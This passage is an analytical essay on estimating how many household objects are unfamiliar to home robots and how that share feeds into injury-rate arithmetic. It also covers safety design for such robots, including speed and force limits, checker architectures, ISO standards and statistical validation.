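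Video makes the problem worse because it shows the same object many times. *EgoObjects* (2023) describes a set of first-person videos with 14,400 distinct objects, each appearing in about 45 labelled images. Treating every label as an observation would give about 645,000 observations and hardly any kind of object that occurred only once, so the Good–Turing estimate would be close to zero. To estimate the unseen share, each object should count once, however often it appears in the video. *A solution to generalized learning from small training sets* (2025) studies this kind of repetition in infants, who see the same individual objects at home again and again.

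A better estimate for a new home treats the home as the unit. Leave out one home at a time and see how many of its objects belong to kinds found in none of the others:

unseen share in a new home ≈ objects whose kind occurs in only one home / all objects

For the two refrigerators, this gives (2 + 21) / 175 ≈ 13%, against 5% from the ordinary formula. Two homes are too few for the 13% to mean much. With all 32 of the Los Angeles homes, the same calculation would estimate how much of a home's contents is new to a robot that already knows the other 31. Each home's result is worth publishing along with the average, because a customer lives in only one home, and it may well be the one with 27%. Researchers who use EPIC-KITCHENS-100 already do something similar by reporting results separately for people who did not appear in the training videos.

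Leaving homes out cannot correct for types of household that are missing from the sample. Every family in the Los Angeles study had two working parents, owned its home and had a child aged 7 to 12. Arnold and colleagues estimate that each new child increases a family's possessions by 30% during the preschool years. An estimate of the unseen share based on these homes would include many toys and might miss most of what an 85-year-old keeps by the bed.

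### New products

The estimates also describe a home's contents at one moment. When Arnold and colleagues published their study, they noted that flat screens had already replaced the bulky televisions in their photographs. A robot maker's object list based on those homes would include video tapes but not air fryers. Arnold and colleagues also mention that American companies introduce 10,000 new processed foods a year.

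Most new products are new designs of existing kinds, such as a new cereal in an ordinary cereal box. Suppose that each year 2% of the objects in a home (an invented figure) are replaced by kinds that did not exist the year before. A list that covered 95% of objects at launch would then cover about 89% after three years (0.95 × 0.98³) if nobody updated it. That loss of about six points is three times the two-point gain from doubling the list in the refrigerator example. None of the inventories measures the real rate of change, but repeating the count in a few homes every year would.

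### What counts as one kind

The UCLA team counted 248 dolls and figures on a shelf in one girl's bedroom, including 165 Beanie Babies. The published table divides them into seven kinds, two of which occur once (a troll and a miniature castle), so the Good–Turing estimate is 2/248, or 0.8%. If every Beanie Baby is a different animal and counts as its own kind, the same formula gives 167/248, or 67%, for the same shelf.

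Anyone reporting an unseen share therefore needs to state how finely they divided objects into kinds. EPIC-KITCHENS had 352 noun classes in its first version and 300 in its second, even though the second contained more footage and more kitchens. The drop must come from how the team grouped the names.

Even with a fixed policy, people do not name things consistently. ADE20K's expert relabelled 61 photographs after six months and gave 6% of the image area a different name, such as "truck" instead of "car". The better of two outside annotators used different names from the expert over 15% of the area. A stray synonym can create a kind that seems to occur only once, and Good–Turing depends entirely on such kinds. Merging "lists", "rosters" and "charts" with "schedules" on the refrigerators would reduce Φ₁ from nine to six and the estimate from 5.1% to 3.4%. Barriuso and Torralba (2012) stress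 the need to keep a running list of names to avoid synonyms. Their *Notes on image annotation*, which records Barriuso's experience of labelling images for such collections, also reports that many classes occur only a few times, so the problem affects much of the list.

It makes sense to treat objects as different kinds when the robot would have to act differently with them. It can treat all Beanie Babies alike, but it should not group medicine tablets with sweets just because both come in small packets. A developer could also calculate the unseen share for both broad and narrow kinds, and publish both results.

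### New kinds and unfamiliar looks

Two objects with the same name may look quite different. *Pinpointing Why Object Recognition Performance Degrades Across Income Levels and Geographies* (2023) lists the household classes whose pictures differ most between low- and high-income homes. Radios differ in colour, shape and subtype, nappies in colour, shape and texture, and kitchen sinks in shape, background and the angle of the picture. A robot trained in rich homes has seen sinks, so they don't count towards its unseen share, but it may still fail to recognise a basin on a stand. In EgoObjects, an average of 39 distinct objects share each name, and a robot that has seen a few of them may still be unprepared for the rest.

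Unfamiliar categories are not always harder to recognise. In the HomeRobot simulations, categories missing from the training data were hardly any harder to find. *Class-agnostic 3D Segmentation by Granularity-Consistent Automatic 2D Mask Tracking* (2025) tested a zero-shot method on the 200 classes of the indoor scans, divided into three groups by how often they occur in the training data. The method scored 10.3 on the rarest group, which includes guitars and stuffed animals, and 6.9 on the most common group, which includes walls and floors. This shows that a class with few examples in the scans need not be harder for a model trained on many examples from the web. It does not show that rarity helps, because all the scores are low and a guitar is easier to outline than a floor.

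If 5% of a home's objects are new to the robot, its recognition failure rate could therefore be well below or well above 5%. A developer counting objects in homes could find out which by also running the robot's detector on each object and recording errors separately for new kinds, new designs of known kinds, and objects the robot has seen before. This adds little work once someone is in the home with a camera and a list.

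## Using the estimated rate in safety design

Knowing that 5% of a home's contents is new to a robot does not tell a designer how dangerous that is, since most unfamiliar things are as harmless as a wooden owl. Getting from objects to injuries takes two more factors:

harm per hour = objects met per hour × unseen share × chance of an unsafe action when the robot doesn't recognise the object × chance that the unsafe action does harm

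An unsafe action might be carrying an open bottle upside down or leaving a strip of tablets on a low table. Harm here means an injury that needs treatment. A developer has to define harm first because standards define it differently. The car standards discussed below count only injury to people, while the scope of ISO 13482, the International Organization for Standardization's standard for personal care robots, includes pets and property where appropriate, as "safety-related objects" (ISO, 2014).

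### One robot and a fleet of 100,000

Take a robot that tidies for two hours a day, or 730 hours a year.

| Factor | Value | Basis | One robot, per year | 100,000 robots, per year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Objects met | 30 an hour | Assumed | 21,900 | 2.2 billion |
| Of a kind new to the robot | 5% | Measured, but only on two refrigerator doors | 1,100 | 110 million |
| Unsafe action | 1 in 100 | Assumed | 11 | 1.1 million |
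| Harm | 1 in 1,000 | Assumed | 0.011 | 1,100 |

The fleet would cause three injuries a day, even though each household would average one in about 90 years. It will be some time before a fleet of robots with arms is that large. The International Federation of Robotics counted about 7,000 full-size humanoids sold in 2025, all for commercial use, according to LiveNews.co.nz's *Global Sales of Professional Service Robots Surge 24%* (2026).

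The calculation treats every object of a new kind as unrecognised, which is too pessimistic because OK-Robot found most of the objects that weren't on its list. But the calculation also leaves out familiar objects in unfamiliar situations, such as an inhaler in a toddler's hand, so the true rate could be higher or lower than the estimate.

The 1,100 is very uncertain. Suppose the number of objects could be wrong by a factor of two in either direction, the unseen share by a factor of three, and each of the two chances by a factor of ten. If these errors are independent, they combine to

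√(log²2 + log²3 + log²10 + log²10) = log 33

so the fleet might injure anywhere from about 33 to 36,000 people a year. Learning the unseen share exactly would reduce the factor of 33 only to 28. Learning the chance of an unsafe action to within a factor of two would reduce it to 15. The two assumed chances dominate the uncertainty, and more counting of household objects would barely help.

The chance of an unsafe action is also the easier of the two to measure, because a laboratory can test a robot with many unfamiliar objects. If the robot acted unsafely with 10 of 1,000 such objects, the true chance would probably be between 0.5% and 1.8%. *Towards more efficient quantitative safety validation of residual risk* (Betschinske, Schrimpf and colleagues, 2025) describes the same split for cars. One study estimates how often a triggering condition occurs, and another estimates how often the car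 responds badly to it. If each estimate is an upper limit with 97.5% confidence, their product is an upper limit with at least 95% confidence.

ISO 21448, a 2022 standard for cars, adopted that method from earlier research. The standard covers hazards that arise when nothing has broken but the design or its specification is inadequate for some situation. One of its annexes multiplies factors much like the ones above. In *On Quantification for SOTIF Validation of Automated Driving Systems*, Putze, Westhofen and colleagues (2023) object that a single multiplication isn't enough when several kinds of behaviour can cause the same harm, because the risks have to be added up. They also point out that the factors depend on the system, since a car's choice of route affects what it meets. Both objections apply to home robots. A robot that opens drawers meets stranger objects than one that clears tables,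 and an average chance of harm of 1 in 1,000 combines the risks from cushions and blades.

### When more labels stop paying

Philip Koopman, a Carnegie Mellon University engineer who has worked on self-driving car safety for about 30 years, has made the best-known argument against relying on finding and fixing surprises one by one. Koopman (2018), in *Software Risk and Autonomy*, imagines a car that meets an unsafe surprise every million miles and is tested for a billion miles. If there are 100 equally common kinds of surprise, each turns up about ten times, and engineers can fix them all. If there are 100,000 equally common kinds, the test reveals only 1% of them, and fixing those lengthens the interval between surprises from 1 million miles to 1.01 million. The car starts with the same rate of surprises in both cases, so engineers cannot tell from that rate whether fixing will work.

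Finding rare objects is a problem mainly before a home robot is launched. Suppose one in ten million of the objects a robot meets is of a particular kind. Ten test robots working for a year would have about a 2% chance of meeting that kind even once, while the fleet in customers' homes would meet it about 220 times a year. After launch, the difficulty is getting the robots to notice rare objects and having people sort through 110 million encounters a year.

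Even with perfect reporting, each further name does less. The labelled photographs in ADE20K suggested that a collection has to grow almost sixfold to halve the unseen share, which at the same rate of growth means 2.8 times as many names. If 2,000 names leave 5% unseen (an assumption), the fleet's figures are as follows:

| Names on the list | Unseen share | Injuries per year | Injuries prevented per 1,000 names added |
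|---|---|---|---|
| 2,000 | 5% | 1,100 | |
| 5,700 | 2.5% | 550 | 150 |
| 16,000 | 1.25% | 270 | 27 |
| 45,000 | 0.6% | 140 | 5 |

The last column is an average over all the names added since the row above, and the first thousand of them prevent more than the last thousand. It also overstates the benefit, because a name does not always remove the danger and a longer list produces more false matches.

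Adding names is no longer the best use of money once the same amount would prevent more injuries elsewhere. At 16,000 names, adding another thousand would prevent about 11 injuries a year, while a softer gripper that made unsafe actions 10% less likely to injure anyone would prevent 27.

A vision-language-action model has no list to extend, so the developer has to collect training data, and that may not work. Koopman, in *Edge Cases and the Long Tail of Safety*, cites a school district that tried without success to help train Waymo's driverless cars to stop for school buses. He speculates that unwanted behaviour is hard to train out of a system trained end to end, from camera to steering.

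### A rare blade and a common cushion

The table above adds names in order of frequency, which is how lists tend to grow when developers name whatever they see most. For safety, each name should instead be ranked by the harm it prevents:

value of a name = how often the robot meets the object × chance of an unsafe action without the name × chance of harm

All the figures below are invented, for objects that the list doesn't yet include:

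| Object | Share of objects met | Fleet encounters per year | Unsafe action | Harm | Injuries per year |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Floor cushion | 1 in 1,000 | 2.2 million | 1% | 1 in 100,000 | 0.2 |
| Strip of tablets | 1 in 10,000 | 220,000 | 5% | 1 in 1,000 | 11 |
| Loose craft blade | 1 in 100,000 | 22,000 | 10% | 1 in 100 | 22 |

Adding the blade to the robot's list of object names prevents a hundred times as many injuries as adding the cushion, even though the robot meets the cushion a hundred times as often. OK-Robot's list had "bathroom stall" but no knife. Koopman writes of cars that risk matters more than frequency when lives are at stake. ISO 21448, which divides driving scenarios by whether they are known and whether they are hazardous, includes a similar warning. *Statistical Modelling of Driving Scenarios in Road Traffic using Fleet Data* (2024) notes that the areas in the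 standard's diagram represent the number of scenarios, not their risk.

The method can only rank hazards that someone has already thought of. Broad labels partly reduce this problem. A detector trained to find sharp edges could cover the craft blade, the mandoline and the broken glass without a name for any of them, though it would also raise some false alarms about harmless utensils such as cake slices.

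### What it costs to stop and ask

A robot could stop and ask whenever it meets something it doesn't recognise. With 1.5 unfamiliar objects an hour, a perfect version of this rule would produce three questions a day.

A real robot would miss some unfamiliar objects and ask about some familiar ones. If it catches 80% of the unfamiliar ones and wrongly queries 5% of the rest, it asks

0.8 × 1.5 + 0.05 × 28.5 ≈ 2.6 questions an hour

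or about five a day, more than half of them unnecessary. In a home where 27% of objects are new, like the second refrigerator door in the last section's example, there would be about 15 a day. The 80% may be optimistic, judging by how many wrong labels survived the confidence filter in the tests by Miller and colleagues.

Remembering the answers would help a great deal. The Los Angeles researchers counted 2,260 visible objects in three rooms of one house, and 5% of that is 113. At three questions a day, a robot that remembered each answer would have asked about all 113 in under six weeks. After that, it would mostly ask about new purchases and false alarms.

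If remote operators answered instead of the family, the fleet of 100,000 would send them about 525,000 questions a day. At one minute each, that is 8,750 hours of work, or about 1,460 operators doing six productive hours a day, one for every 69 robots. If a fifth of the questions came in a single early-evening hour, the company would need 1,750 operators at once. If memory and fewer false alarms reduced the load to one question per robot every two days, 140 operators would be enough on average. But a company that staffed for the average would be short of operators on Christmas Day, when thousands of homes receive new objects. Koopman describes a similar problem for driverless taxis, which may all need help at once in a power cut.

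If an answer costs 30 cents of an operator's time, each question about a truly unfamiliar object costs 66 cents once false alarms are included. Under the assumed probabilities, one in 100,000 such questions prevents an injury, so preventing one injury costs about $66,000. That may be worth paying to prevent a severe burn but not a small cut, which is a reason to have the robot ask mainly about objects that look sharp, hot or small enough to swallow.

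Koopman lists four conditions for remote help to work. The machine must detect when it needs help, the helper must understand the scene, the helper must have enough time and control to fix the problem, and the company must guard against the helper's mistakes. He calls the first a huge technical challenge, because learned systems tend to be overconfident about cases they were not trained on. HomeLoop's models, which shut off stoves before taking a picture, would not have requested help. In the example, unfamiliar objects that the robot does not ask an operator about still cause 220 injuries a year, however good the operators are.

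### Protection that needs no name

How low does the unseen share have to be? Suppose the public would accept one treatable injury per 10 million robot hours, or about seven a year for the fleet. This is an assumption, and a lenient one beside civil aviation, where, as Putze and colleagues note, catastrophic failures must occur less than once in a billion hours. Turning the formula round gives

largest acceptable unseen share = 0.0000001 / (30 × 0.01 × 0.001) ≈ 0.03%

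That is 150 times lower than 5%. By the growth rate used above, reaching it through labels alone would take about 3.7 million names.

Nobody could prove that the target had been reached, either. The Good–Turing estimate from the last section has a typical error of up to 0.8 percentage points for 10,000 independent objects. A developer could instead look for an unbroken run of familiar objects, but it would have to include about 9,000 independent objects, and objects from the same home are not independent. If each home counted as about ten independent objects, as in an earlier example, the run would have to cover about 900 homes.

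If the acceptable unseen share is lower than the developer can demonstrate, protection against that harm must not depend on recognition. Labels and questions still help. In the example, asking questions cuts injuries to a fifth, and a list of 16,000 names cuts them to a quarter of that, if the two effects multiply. The injury rate is still seven or eight times too high, so the remaining reduction has to come from making unsafe actions less harmful.

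Koopman recommends a design in which a complicated learned system, the "doer", runs the machine, and a much simpler "checker", built with conventional software methods, stops it from leaving a region known to be safe. The checker is responsible for all of the safety, so nobody has to prove that the doer is safe. In a home robot, the checker could read joint speeds, contact forces and distances, none of which requires the robot to recognise an object.

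| Danger | Protection without object names | What it misses |
|---|---|---|
| The arm hits someone | Low speed and force near any obstacle | A blade in the gripper, which cuts at low force |
| A held object cuts or burns someone | Keep whatever the robot is holding well away from every obstacle that isn't its destination | A person who reaches for it |
| The robot leaves something within a child's reach | Put unnamed objects back where they were | A dangerous object with a harmless label |

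Speed limits are effective because halving a robot's speed cuts the energy of a collision to a quarter. Distance limits need more care. A rule to stay 50 cm from people works only if the robot recognises people. A rule to stay 50 cm from everything avoids that problem, but the robot then can't put a plate in a cupboard unless the rule makes an exception for its destination. That exception is a weak point because the robot has to identify the destination correctly.

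The third protection allows the robot to move only things it has positively identified as harmless. Safety rules usually list what is forbidden instead, but a rule against moving medicines fails whenever the robot doesn't recognise a medicine. Under the third protection, an unrecognised object stays where it is, which is the safer error, although it means a tidying robot leaves 5% of the mess.

The published edition of ISO 13482, the standard that should settle such matters for home robots, dates from 2014. In mid-2026 ISO's catalogue page for the second edition, *Robotics — Safety requirements for service robots*, still listed it as a final draft awaiting approval, although *Service Robots, EN ISO 13482 & UL 3300*, from the certification company Intertek, already refers to an "EN ISO 13482:2026". The draft released for comment, ISO's *Robotics — Safety requirements for service robots* (2024),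 has clauses on collisions, speed control, force control, object sensing, and autonomous decisions and actions. For autonomous decisions, it puts inherently safe design ahead of added safeguards and user instructions, which fits the argument here. The draft's list of main changes mentions cyber-security, lifts and wearable robots but not object recognition. The draft also excludes cleaning robots, which have their own standards, so most robots now in homes fall outside it.

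Jae-Seong Lee, a technology policy researcher at a Korean institute, argues that the update is too weak. According to IEEE Spectrum's *Home Robot Safety Is All About Relationships* (2026), the update covers hazard identification and risk assessment but provides no limits, test methods or enforcement for the complexities of people and robots working together. A maker would therefore have to choose its own acceptable injury rate, as in the example above.

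### How many hours without an injury

To meet ISO 21448, car makers have to show that the remaining risk from unknown hazardous scenarios is acceptably low, then keep checking their estimate of that risk after the car is on sale. Nobody can list unknown scenarios, so the evidence has to be statistical. The simplest kind is a long period of use in which nothing goes wrong.

The *rule of three* gives an upper limit on the harm rate after a period without harm. If no harm occurs in n hours, the rate is below 3/n per hour with 95% confidence. The rule uses 3 because the chance of seeing no events when λ are expected is e^(−λ), which falls to 5% at λ ≈ 3. *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals* traces the rule in medical literature to 1975, and drug regulators still use it for side effects that never appeared in trials.

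| Claim: at most one injury per | Injury-free hours needed | One robot | 100 test robots | 100,000 robots |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 hours | 3,000 | 4 years | 15 days | 22 minutes |
| 67,000 hours (the estimate above) | 200,000 | 270 years | 2.7 years | 1 day |
| 10 million hours | 30 million | 41,000 years | 410 years | 5 months |

A trial the size of the German companion-robot study, about 3,000 hours, could at best support the first row. The hours needed for the last row can't be collected before launch. After launch, the fleet collects them in five months, but if the estimate of 1,100 injuries a year is right, about 450 customers will have been hurt by then.

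Car makers have the same problem. Kalra and Paddock concluded in *Driving to Safety* that test driving alone cannot demonstrate the safety of automated cars. *The Problem with Test Driving Autonomous Vehicles* reports that a fleet would have to drive 275 million miles without a death to show that it matches the American rate of 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles. The rule of three gives the same number.

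The rule also has conditions that a company can easily break. The rate must stay constant, so after a major software update, earlier hours are weaker evidence. The test must cover the homes where customers will use the robot. Someone must also be looking for injuries, since they could otherwise go unrecorded. *Systematic reviews of adverse effects* stresses the same point for medicine, where a study that detects no adverse events may have missed some. If an injury happens, the team can't just extend the test until the results look good again, because Betschinske and colleagues explain that this raises the chance of passing an unsafe system by luck. A plan that allows one injury from the start needs a test about 4.7 times as long as the claimed interval, instead of three times.

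Counting unsafe actions is a faster way to check the claim. If one unsafe action in 1,000 causes an injury, a limit of one injury per 10 million hours corresponds to one unsafe action per 10,000 hours. A test of 100 robots could show in 150 days whether a design meets that limit. At the rate assumed earlier, the 100 robots together would take about three unsafe actions a day, so the robot in the example would fail at once. The weakness of this method is that somebody still has to justify the one-in-1,000 figure.

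Operating hours need not be the only evidence of safety. A contributor to a system-safety mailing list, in a thread called *Autonomous Vehicle Safety*, points out that nobody builds a car without precautions, and treats accident-free driving as adding to the confidence those precautions already justify. Similarly, a home robot with a well-tested speed limiter justifies more initial confidence than one with only a long list of object names.

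### Where the comparison with driving fails

Much of this reasoning comes from cars, and some of it transfers badly to homes. In *Beyond the CES hype*, Corso (2026), a computer-vision professor, argues for copying the car industry's step-by-step approach, but expects robots in private homes to meet far more unexpected situations than cars do because every building and household differs. Roads at least share signs, markings and traffic law.

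Most of those situations are less dangerous, though. A 1,500 kg car at 50 km/h has about 145,000 joules of kinetic energy, compared with about four for a 30 kg robot moving at half a metre per second. A car that halts in a fast lane may cause a crash, but a home robot can usually stop safely where it is, unless it is holding a hot pan or blocking the stairs. Stopping, asking and moving slowly therefore have much smaller drawbacks as protections indoors than on the road.

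Car makers can also use human drivers as a benchmark. ISO 21448's worked example limits false emergency braking by comparing it with the rate of rear-end collisions among human drivers, taken from traffic statistics. Home robot makers have no equally ready figure for injuries per hour of tidying. The car industry uses remote human help when a vehicle meets something unexpected, but in a home this lets a stranger see into private rooms such as bedrooms. Corso says another human is not the answer in the home, although 1X already offers remote human help there.

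The biggest doubt is whether the hazards a home robot meets have a heavy tail. *Positive Trust Balance for Self-Driving Car Deployment* (2020) warns that with a heavy tail of triggering events, finding enough of the unknown hazards to satisfy a process like ISO 21448's may be economically infeasible. The household inventories show a long tail of objects, but this doesn't establish a heavy tail of hazards, since a thousand rare ornaments may be dangerous in the same two ways, by breaking or by being swallowed. In that case a few general protections would cover most of the tail. Even for cars, the long-tail problem has no rigorous definition, according to Liu and Feng (2022) in *“Curse of rarity” for autonomous vehicles*.

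### If ordinary objects cause most injuries

A sceptic could accept all of this and still argue that the effort spent on unfamiliar things is misplaced, because familiar things make up 95% of what a robot meets and may well cause most of the injuries. A robot may recognise a mug and still spill the coffee in it, or back into someone's ankle while carrying a towel.

The arithmetic favours the sceptic unless unfamiliar objects are much more dangerous. If U is the unseen share and r is the danger of an unfamiliar object relative to a familiar one, per encounter, then

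share of harm from unfamiliar objects = U r / (U r + 1 − U)

| r | Share of harm when U = 5% |
|---|---|
| 1 | 5% |
| 10 | 34% |
| 19 | 50% |
| 100 | 84% |

Unfamiliar objects would have to be 19 times as dangerous as familiar ones to cause half the harm. The trials show no such gap in ordinary performance. OK-Robot failed to find unlisted objects at most about 1.5 times as often as listed ones, and in the HomeRobot simulations new object categories made almost no difference to performance.

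Those trials measured failed errands, but harm may follow a different pattern because some safety rules apply only when the robot can name the object. The arm that Brunke and colleagues tested stopped breaking such rules once its filter could use object names. r could be far above 19 for hazards controlled only by rules of this kind, but it is probably close to 1 for collisions with the arm.

Koopman would reject the distinction. He counts any situation under-represented in training as an edge case, even a common one, and says that if a car makes a mistake without an equipment fault, it has by definition met one. By that definition, a spilled coffee is also an edge case, and no injury record could show that effort spent on edge cases was misplaced. That claim can be tested only if reviewers decide which situations were unfamiliar without knowing whether anyone was hurt.

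Both sides agree that limits on speed, force and distance should come first. These limits protect people whether or not the robot recognises an object, so a company can adopt them without knowing r. The two sides disagree about whether to spend the remaining money on recognising more objects or on handling known ones more carefully. That decision should consider who is injured as well as how many injuries occur. Koopman and Widen (2024), in *Breaking the Tyranny of Net Risk Metrics for Automated Vehicle Safety*, warn that a lower overall risk can conceal a transfer of risk from one group to another. For example, a robot that prevents ten back injuries in adults but poisons one toddler reduces total injuries while shifting risk to children.

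To estimate r, a company would need two sets of records from the same fleet. One would contain injuries and near misses, each marked with whether the kind of object was new to the robot and whether the robot had identified it correctly. The other would contain encounters picked at random, marked in the same way, to show how common unfamiliar objects are when nothing goes wrong. If 60 of 200 incidents involved unfamiliar kinds, against 5% of the random encounters, then

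r = (60/140) / (5/95) ≈ 8

and unfamiliar objects would account for 30% of incidents, give or take six points. The company should repeat the calculation for serious injuries alone, because an r of 8 for all incidents could hide an r of 1 for bruises and 50 for poisonings.
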